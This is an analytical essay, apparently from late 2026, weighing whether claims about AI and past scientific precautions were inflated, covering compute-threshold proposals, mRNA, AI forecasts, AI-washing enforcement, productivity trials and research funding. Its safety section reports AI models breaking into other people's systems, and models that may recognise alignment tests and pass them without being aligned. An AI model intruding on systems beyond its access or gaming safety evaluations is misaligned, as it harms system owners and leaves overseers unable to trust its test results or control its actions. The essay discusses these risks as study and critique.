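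### Limits on computing power

Some people who feared extinction proposed laws based on how much computing went into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of adjustable weights in the model times the number of word fragments in its training text. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, had 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion fragments, so the estimate is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

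Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, collected several of these proposals in *2024*, a hostile review of the year in Techdirt. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open models, whose weights anyone can download, above 10²³ FLOP. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, wanted a cap at 10²⁴. The International Center for Future Generations proposed prohibiting the open release of advanced models at 10²⁵ or more. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict regulation from the same threshold, which it said would cover fewer than ten existing systems.

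The proposed ban at 10²³ operations would have covered Llama 2. In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 trained with almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations, above every one of these proposed limits, and no catastrophe followed. Weiss-Blatt said the proposals were ridiculous when they were made and became more so afterwards. The investor Rohit Krishnan said the danger line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today".

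Supporters of such limits reply that a precaution wasn't necessarily a mistake just because no disaster followed, any more than wearing a seat belt is a mistake when you arrive safely. Few of them had predicted that the disaster would come within a year.

The reply is sound for cautious claims but poor for confident ones, as some invented numbers show. If you think models above some line are equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10 percent chance of disaster each year, then after three quiet years you should still put the chance that they are dangerous at 42 percent. If the yearly chance you feared was 50 percent, that figure should fall to 11 percent. The quiet since 2023 is therefore strong evidence against the claim that disaster was close to certain, but little evidence against the claim that the risk was small but serious.

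It is fairer to judge the proposals by what people knew when they made them. BLOOM, a model from an international group of researchers, had used roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and anyone had been able to download it since July 2022. That made a threshold of 10²³ difficult to justify on the grounds that models above it were dangerous. There was no such record for open models above 10²⁵, so a threshold there was more defensible. The evidence needed also depends on what a rule requires. Much weaker evidence can justify testing a model before release than banning its release, but Weiss-Blatt writes as if every proposal predicted doom beyond its threshold.

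Governments mostly chose the milder kind of threshold. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties from 10²⁵. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of models above 10²⁶, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, was not a claim that the danger had been overstated.

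The outright bans never became law, so they distorted nothing. If the 10²³ ban had passed, independent researchers would have lost models whose internals they now study to learn how AI works. The ban could also have been hard to correct, because it would have prevented much of the evidence about whether it was necessary. The recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, had a procedure for changing them, and every experiment they allowed produced such evidence.

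### The doubts about mRNA

Misplaced doubts are harder to find than misplaced fears. Machine translation, neural networks and British AI all lost funding after well-known critiques that historians can still read, but most doubts are recorded only in rejection letters.

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin injected mRNA into mice, whose muscles then made the protein it coded for. In principle, doctors could use this to make a patient's body produce its own medicine or vaccine. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, applied for grants to develop the idea, but reviewers kept turning her down, and in 1995 the university demoted her.

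The reviewers had reasons to doubt mRNA, which breaks down quickly and had caused severe inflammation in animals. In 2005 Karikó and her colleague Drew Weissman showed that replacing one of its four building blocks with a slightly altered one largely prevented the immune reaction. Nature rejected the paper as an incremental advance, and few people noticed it when it appeared elsewhere. Fifteen years later, the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna both used altered mRNA of this type. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

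Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year, but none of that number should be counted as harm from the reviewers' doubts, because the vaccines arrived within a year of the virus. The mRNA vaccines also needed tiny fat droplets to carry the mRNA into cells, and regulators didn't approve a drug that used such droplets until 2018. With more money in the 1990s, Karikó might have solved the inflammation problem some years sooner and then had to wait for the droplets. The doubts more likely delayed other vaccines and treatments, though nobody can say which.

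The reviewers' doubts before 2005 were mostly reasonable if they meant that serious problems remained unsolved, but went beyond the evidence if they meant that the problems had no solution. Grant reviews are normally confidential, so it is difficult to tell which they meant.

### Why we miss the discoveries that nobody made

Karikó is famous because she carried on. Suppose funders reject 10 proposals that would have led to something important, and one in ten rejected scientists persists without the money. On average, the world will hear about one of those mistakes and never learn of the other nine. Failures that were funded are much easier to count. Auditors could add up the $62 million that MD Anderson spent on its Watson-based adviser, but there is no such record for a drug that was never developed.

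This makes funders look better at rejecting proposals than they are. The fame of the exceptions has the opposite effect, because the 990 scientists whose ideas didn't work get much less attention. We therefore can't judge from one story about mRNA whether funders are too sceptical in general. Some funders now choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers can't rank. If they followed the rejected proposals as well as the funded ones for twenty years, they would have a much better idea of what is lost when a proposal is rejected.

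### When to act on an uncertain claim

*Big bang, low bar* disagrees with Nature's editorial. Its title suggests that the larger a possible disaster is, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If a precaution costs 1 and would halve the chance of a disaster costing 1,000, it is worth taking when the chance without it is above 0.2 percent. Someone who thinks the warning is almost certainly wrong could therefore still support the precaution.

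But precautions can block benefits too. If this one also has a 1 percent chance of preventing a discovery worth 500, its expected cost rises from 1 to 6, and it is worth taking only if the probability of harm is above 1.2 percent. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have ruled out bacterial insulin and the modern hepatitis B vaccine. A seven-month pause risked far less and gave people time to learn more.

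The arithmetic also fails if people can invent a bigger disaster. If the imagined loss is a million, a chance of one in 500,000 is enough to justify the original precaution. Nobody can estimate a chance that small, so almost any invented disaster could justify it. People therefore need an independent reason to think that the harm could happen. Pollack could point to tumours in hamsters, whereas people who feared grey goo in 2003 had a design on paper for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

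An unlikely promise can justify a small bet in the same way. A funder who had given Karikó a modest grant in 1990 could have lost only the grant. But thousands of applicants can make the same argument, and a funder can't fund them all. The argument supports setting aside part of a budget for unlikely projects, but it doesn't help the funder choose among them.

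## Are today's claims about AI inflated?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions that others had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

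Eleven months later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Weil's claim was still inflated, because nothing GPT-5 had done supported it. But anyone who judged from the episode what AI would soon do in mathematics would have badly underestimated it.

Claims about AI's abilities, timelines, products, economic value and safety have turned out very differently from one another, so asking whether AI in general is overhyped doesn't help much.

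### What AI can do now

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, came out the same month.

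Live Science reported a dispute over credit for OpenAI's result. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, saying that the agents found the solution unaided would be an exaggeration, but that wouldn't affect the correctness of the proof.

Test scores have risen quickly too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the gain may not reflect greater ability. Fable could use tools, and answers may have leaked into its training data because many of the questions have been public for well over a year. Some of the exam's official answers were also wrong. In October, the testing firm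 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 68 percent on a refined version with 1,000 questions.

Exam results are weak evidence that a model can do a job. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have pointed out. *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 guide for policymakers from the European think tank CFG, repeats their point. The proofs are much better evidence of ability because nobody could have leaked the answers, but they cover only mathematics, where the agents can use a computer to check whether they have succeeded.

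Most work has no such check. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, so a company that called it a replacement for its researchers that month would have been exaggerating.

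### Forecasts with dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for probabilities on questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. Some were experts in those fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
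|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

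People who run AI companies have tended to err the other way. By September 2026, the small website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the famous predictions it tracks in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The prediction of an Olympiad medal came true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. Five predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the site picks high-profile ones, as the Beating study of 239 promises also seems to have done.

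Another of the failed predictions came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. That October he said this was already true inside Anthropic. In a securities filing a year later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That was 18 months after the forecast, three times the longest wait Amodei had allowed, and the figure covers only one company, which makes coding tools. In February 2026 METR put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4 percent of the changes that programmers submit on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Other companies' tools added to that share, but Amodei's forecast was still clearly inflated about the date. It was right about the direction, though many programmers had laughed at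 it.

The best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research during 2027. The writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that can match people at most tasks, but many readers missed that they also thought it would more likely than not come later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the story's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

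Their own forecasts have changed since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that, before 2029, a company would prefer AI researchers working alone to the world's best human team working without AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

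Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of an estimate from METR, which judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4 percent.

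METR also said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7, which is roughly 2 raised to the power of 0.8. Raising 1.3 to the same power gives about 1.2, which would have surprised them much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range.

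Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In a November debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself beyond any human expert) before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He has long argued that research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so replacing the researchers speeds it up less than one might think. If he is right, Anthropic's acceleration should level off as its agents wait for computing power, whereas Lifland and colleagues' view implies that it should increase through 2027.

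Both sides give probabilities and reasons, so neither forecast looks inflated in the way Musk's was. However, the November forecast relies heavily on a number that its readers can't check.

### Products and AI washing

AI washing means selling a product or company with false or unsupported statements about its use of AI. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues those that mislead customers. Most of the companies below settled without admitting wrongdoing.

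| Company | Agency and date | What it claimed | What the agency alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had no such system | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support this | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay | FTC, September 2024 | It sold a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the product matched a human lawyer | $193,000 |
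| Evolv | FTC, November 2024 | Its AI scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed weapons, including a knife used in a school stabbing | No fine, but some schools could cancel contracts |
| accessiBe | FTC, January 2025 | Its AI tool made any website meet accessibility standards | It did not | $1 million |
| Presto | SEC, January 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | People had to step in for most orders | No fine |
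| Workado | FTC, April 2025 | Its detector spotted AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | In tests, it managed 53 percent on ordinary text | No fine |

The case involving the most money was a criminal one. In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app's AI could complete purchases on any website. According to prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand.

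The FTC has reversed one of its AI cases. In 2024 it stopped Rytr from offering a tool that wrote reviews, because users could produce fake ones with it. In December 2025, under new leadership and citing the Trump administration's AI plan, it cancelled the order and said the original complaint hadn't met the legal standard. This wasn't a retreat on AI washing, because the FTC had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do, and the new leadership itself brought the Workado case.

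These cases prove that some sellers lied or guessed, but they don't show how many. CFG says AI washing pays off with investors, citing a 2019 article about a survey by the London investment firm MMC Ventures. The firm looked at 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence of AI in about 40 percent of them. But people outside the companies had often applied the AI label, so the 40 percent figure doesn't measure how many companies lied, and it is seven years old. Any company can now rent a capable model for a few dollars, so fewer sellers need to pretend they have AI, and they are more tempted to make up its accuracy figure, as Workado allegedly did.

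### Does AI save time or money?

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but it made the tasks take 19 percent longer. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster (Dubach, 2026).

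The result comes from a few people who already knew their code very well, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. But the gap between what people believed and what was measured matters for every survey in which managers or workers report their own savings. CFG, for example, cites a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 39 percent of respondents reported lower costs from AI, and although some of them were surely right, nobody can tell which ones.

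METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original programmers 18 percent less time (plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

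Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three, or 27.5 percent overall. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent.

TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI sped programmers up by 6 percent overall and by 12 percent on tasks where they had predicted a large benefit, so they seem to have had some idea of where it would help. The programmer who gained most was about 25 percent faster.

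Software projects don't speed up as much as coding does. Dubach estimates that writing code is 25 to 35 percent of the work of producing software. If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and AI does it instantly, the project still takes 70 hours, or longer if people have more code to check. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported on a study that found coding agents produced more code, but companies finished no more software because human reviewers couldn't keep up (quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026).

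The volume of code can be a very misleading measure of AI's effect. Anthropic said its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimated that the company's AI progress had only doubled in speed. Even a doubling would be enormous, and it would make the early-2025 slowdown a poor guide to what the best tools now do for their most expert users.

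*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in January 2025 that agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year, but the survey suggests that this didn't happen at most companies.

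Sceptics' claims about AI can be inflated too. In August 2025 newspapers around the world reported that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots had failed, a figure taken from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The GenAI Divide* reported that 60 percent of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into successful use. The 95 percent therefore includes the 80 percent of organisations that had never run a pilot. Among those that had, one in four succeeded. For general chatbots, 50 percent had run a pilot and 40 percent had succeeded, or four in five. The study also relied on interviews at 52 organisations and a loose definition of success. The 95 percent figure is very weak evidence of how often pilots fail, though a good many clearly do.

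Sales are a rougher test, but they reflect what customers pay for rather than what they report in a questionnaire. People are buying a lot of AI, but less than its sellers told investors to expect. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, but TechCrunch reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

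### Is it safe?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had by mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) as low, up from "very low" six months earlier. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had also discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, and downgraded its earlier assessment. That assessment had therefore claimed more protection than customers and the public were getting, although nobody at Anthropic seems to have known.

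Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything.

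Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, about earlier models, deliberately bad training processes, the actual training and the results of alignment tests. Each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is aligned, and each piece is three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces give odds of 81 to 1, so the chance of misalignment is about 1 percent. But if a misaligned model could produce all four by recognising tests, they may be worth little more than one piece, which leaves the chance at about 25 percent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may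 recognise tests more often than it believes.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has made at least one safety claim that it couldn't sustain. After Claude models broke into other people's systems, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that position, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed it "could have been handled better".

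Anthropic publishes far more than most companies, so outsiders can more easily find mistakes in its claims. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies in general don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them.

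### How the sceptics have done

Narayanan and Kapoor have the best record of the well-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguished what models can do from what people build with them and how quickly organisations change, and they expected organisational change to take decades. AI has solved mathematics problems while some executives see no effect on productivity, which is roughly what they would predict. In late 2025, they also joined members of the *AI 2027* team in a statement that models would probably soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. METR's estimate for Anthropic would be the strongest evidence against their view, because it suggests that at least one organisation has reorganised its work around AI in a year or two, though an AI company is the easiest place for that to happen.

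Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go much further. In *The AI Con* (2025) they call "AI" a marketing term and describe language models as machines that extrude synthetic text. They argue that the models understand nothing, that readers supply the meaning, and that the industry's claims about what the models can do are therefore mostly empty. The Navier–Stokes proof is very strong evidence against that conclusion. Perhaps a machine can prove a theorem without understanding it, but then its lack of understanding tells us little about what it can do. Bender and Hanna's complaints about working conditions, copying and bad products don't depend on this argument.

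The historian Thomas Haigh's main charge, made in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, is that calling language models artificial intelligence leads customers to expect abilities that the models lack, as may have happened with DoNotPay's customers. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a 2025 chapter by a panel under the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that Haigh also asked whether AI had gone from "engines of logic" to "engines of bullshit". That was a fair question about the chatbots of early 2025, which often made up sources, but it fits badly with models whose proofs a computer can check line by line.

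Many AI researchers shared the doubts at the time. In a survey for the same chapter, 79 percent of those who answered the question disagreed that the public's view of AI matched reality, which the panel took to mean that they thought the public's view was overblown. Only about a third of the survey's respondents chose to answer that part, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so. Experts who complain about hype can also underestimate the technology, as the 2022 forecasts show.

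Since 2022, claims about what AI can do have on the whole been understated, with exceptions such as Weil's. Company heads have usually predicted dates that were too early, while independent forecasters greatly underestimated the chance of the progress seen on benchmarks. Some product claims were plainly false, but there is no good estimate of how many. Economic claims have so far been inflated for most firms, but may now be too low for the heaviest users. METR's reviews support the claim that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they don't justify how confidently Anthropic ruled out hidden misalignment.

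## Are claims about AI distorting research and law now?

AI companies received 82.7 percent of the money that American venture capitalists invested in the first nine months of 2026, the highest annual share on record, according to NVCA (2026), the venture capitalists' trade association. The share was 64.3 percent a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), and 35.3 percent in 2021, according to Huxiu.

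Total investment also reached a record, $515.8 billion, so companies outside AI still received about $89 billion. Allowing for the missing quarter, that is about half the roughly $230 billion they received in 2021. But 2021 was a boom year with very low interest rates, so their funding would have fallen somewhat anyway. Fortune also warns that the definition of AI is broad. An accounting software firm now has good reason to call itself an AI company, even if it does much the same work as before.

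Five companies took $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (PitchBook, 2026), a large part of the total. If all five were AI companies, AI still took about 72 percent of the remaining money.

### Grants and jobs

AI has a much smaller share of public research money. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model to sort 58,746 projects that NIH funded in fiscal 2025, and found that AI played a substantial part in 9,363 of them, or 15.9 percent. These projects received 13.4 percent more money on average. NIH may be paying extra for AI, or AI projects may need more data and computing. One year's figures also can't show which projects AI replaced.

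Budget requests give a better idea of what a government would cut first. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF by 55.8 percent but to keep funding for AI and quantum research level, as Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported. Congress refused and gave NSF $8.75 billion. The White House tried again for 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, listed the proposed cuts:

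| Part of NSF | Proposed cut |
|---|---|
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | Directorate eliminated |
| Engineering | 75% |
| Biology | 72% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 67% |
| Computer science | 63% |
| NSF as a whole | 54% |
| Quantum research | 37% |
| AI research | 32% |

NSF's AI funding would fall by a third, but AI's share of the agency's budget would grow by about half. The same request would cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 13 percent and move old infrastructure and climate funds to a new office for AI and quantum technology, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The administration doesn't need hype about AI to propose halving NSF's budget. At most, AI's reputation protected AI funding from the deepest cuts.

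NSF has already cut funding for basic research, though the cuts may have nothing to do with AI. Mervis (2026), in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, reported that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic research programmes by 20 to 30 percent or more, although its overall budget had fallen by only 3 percent. One unit in mathematics and physical sciences lost 30 percent of about $260 million. NSF has not explained the cuts, but people inside and outside the agency suspected that the money was going to "X-Labs", a $1.5 billion scheme to turn discoveries into products. If they are right, NSF moved money from basic research to a scheme that promised new products, but not specifically AI products.

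A subject's share of university hiring can rise while its number of posts falls. In *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, Wills (2024) counted 865 tenure-track computer science posts that American institutions advertised for 2024. The job board AcademicJobs reported 588 for 2026, of which a record 29 percent, or about 171, were in AI, data mining or machine learning. Unless these subjects made up less than a fifth of the posts in 2024, universities advertised fewer jobs in them in 2026.

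### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

The best-known study of AI's effect on research is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. They excluded computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods themselves.

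A language model read the titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total. Measured against experts' labels, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means it missed no papers and wrongly included none. Most of the period predates chatbots, and many of the papers used older methods of finding patterns in data.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. Teams using AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists, with an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams.

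Some of this gap could exist even if AI had no effect, because scientists who publish a lot have more chances to try AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists, for example, may take up new methods sooner.

To measure how wide a range of topics the papers covered, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each batch of papers, they measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of about 200 smaller fields.

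AI papers were also more bunched together on a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers are spread. The first measure depends on the farthest paper, so one very odd paper could distort it. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call the groups that form around AI papers "lonely crowds".

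The study's title goes further than this evidence. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Suppose geologists study 1,000 topics, and AI is useful for 300 of them. A batch of AI papers will cover less ground than a batch of other papers, but geology still covers 1,000 topics. It narrows only if geologists abandon some of the other 700. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI over the whole period, so AI can't have caused that on a large scale, though it could as the share grows.

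### Has science as a whole become narrower?

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers overlapped, using 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. If scientists were crowding into fewer topics, the overlap should have grown.

The overlap hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It grew steadily in computer science, but that growth began well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. In biology and medicine, it seemed to grow much faster after 2022. Most of this apparent increase came from standard wording about licences, data and who did what, which more journals had begun to require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.

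This is good evidence that chatbots hadn't made science much narrower by 2025. It is weaker evidence about what will happen next, since research published in 2025 often began two or three years earlier. Two randomly chosen papers also share very little vocabulary, so the measure might miss a modest shift towards fashionable topics.

The effect could also change direction as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI leads scientists to work more in familiar areas by making that work easier. They move to less familiar areas only when AI becomes capable enough. If the models are right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found among AI papers may be typical of less capable AI.

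### Narrowing within AI

AI researchers have changed subject very quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five leading conferences by topic. Papers about language models numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, when they made up 19 percent of the total. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

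But the conferences also grew, and papers that weren't about language models rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Language models took a larger share of a field that was expanding almost everywhere. At the main conference on language, papers on machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022. Even this may not reflect a loss of interest in translation, because someone who studies how a chatbot translates may describe the work as research on language models.

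Concern that AI research is narrowing predates ChatGPT. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the variety of topics had grown as deep learning spread, then stagnated and perhaps begun to decline. Companies concentrated on language, vision and the hardware needed for larger systems, and paid less attention to health and ethics. Smaller universities seemed to help preserve variety.

### Is it hype, or do the tools work?

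A biology department might replace a retiring crystallographer with someone who works on machine learning because AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins well. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that AlphaFold's database contains more than 200 million predicted structures. The department may regret losing its crystallographer, but nobody would have misled it about the tool.

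King also distinguishes such tools from an "AI scientist", which forms hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. King built early machines of this kind and is optimistic about them. A funder who takes AlphaFold's success as proof that software can run a whole laboratory has confused the two and could fund the wrong thing.

Where a tool spreads is one sign of whether it is useful or just hyped, because we would expect scientists to adopt a useful tool first where they have the data to make it work. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was greatest where data were plentiful and was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority. This counts against the idea that funders' enthusiasm decided which subjects AI researchers chose.

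*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), which examined 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, provides the best sign of fashion in research that uses AI. Such research was concentrated in fewer topics and received more citations than other research, but journals also retracted it more often, except in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering. If AI papers were cited more only because they were better, one would expect fewer retractions. However, retractions are rare, so a few fraudulent authors exploiting AI's popularity could account for many of them.

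In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth complains that funders treat AI as "a magic accelerant" for science. Some of them probably do, and AI probably gets some of its extra money as a result. But the shift in research passes the first two tests much more easily than the third, because tools that work would have attracted money and people anyway. To separate the effect of inflated claims from that of useful tools, a funder could take similar projects that it approved with and without AI and compare their findings in ten years. Until someone does this, the harm from any distortion is unknown.

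### Von der Leyen's forecast

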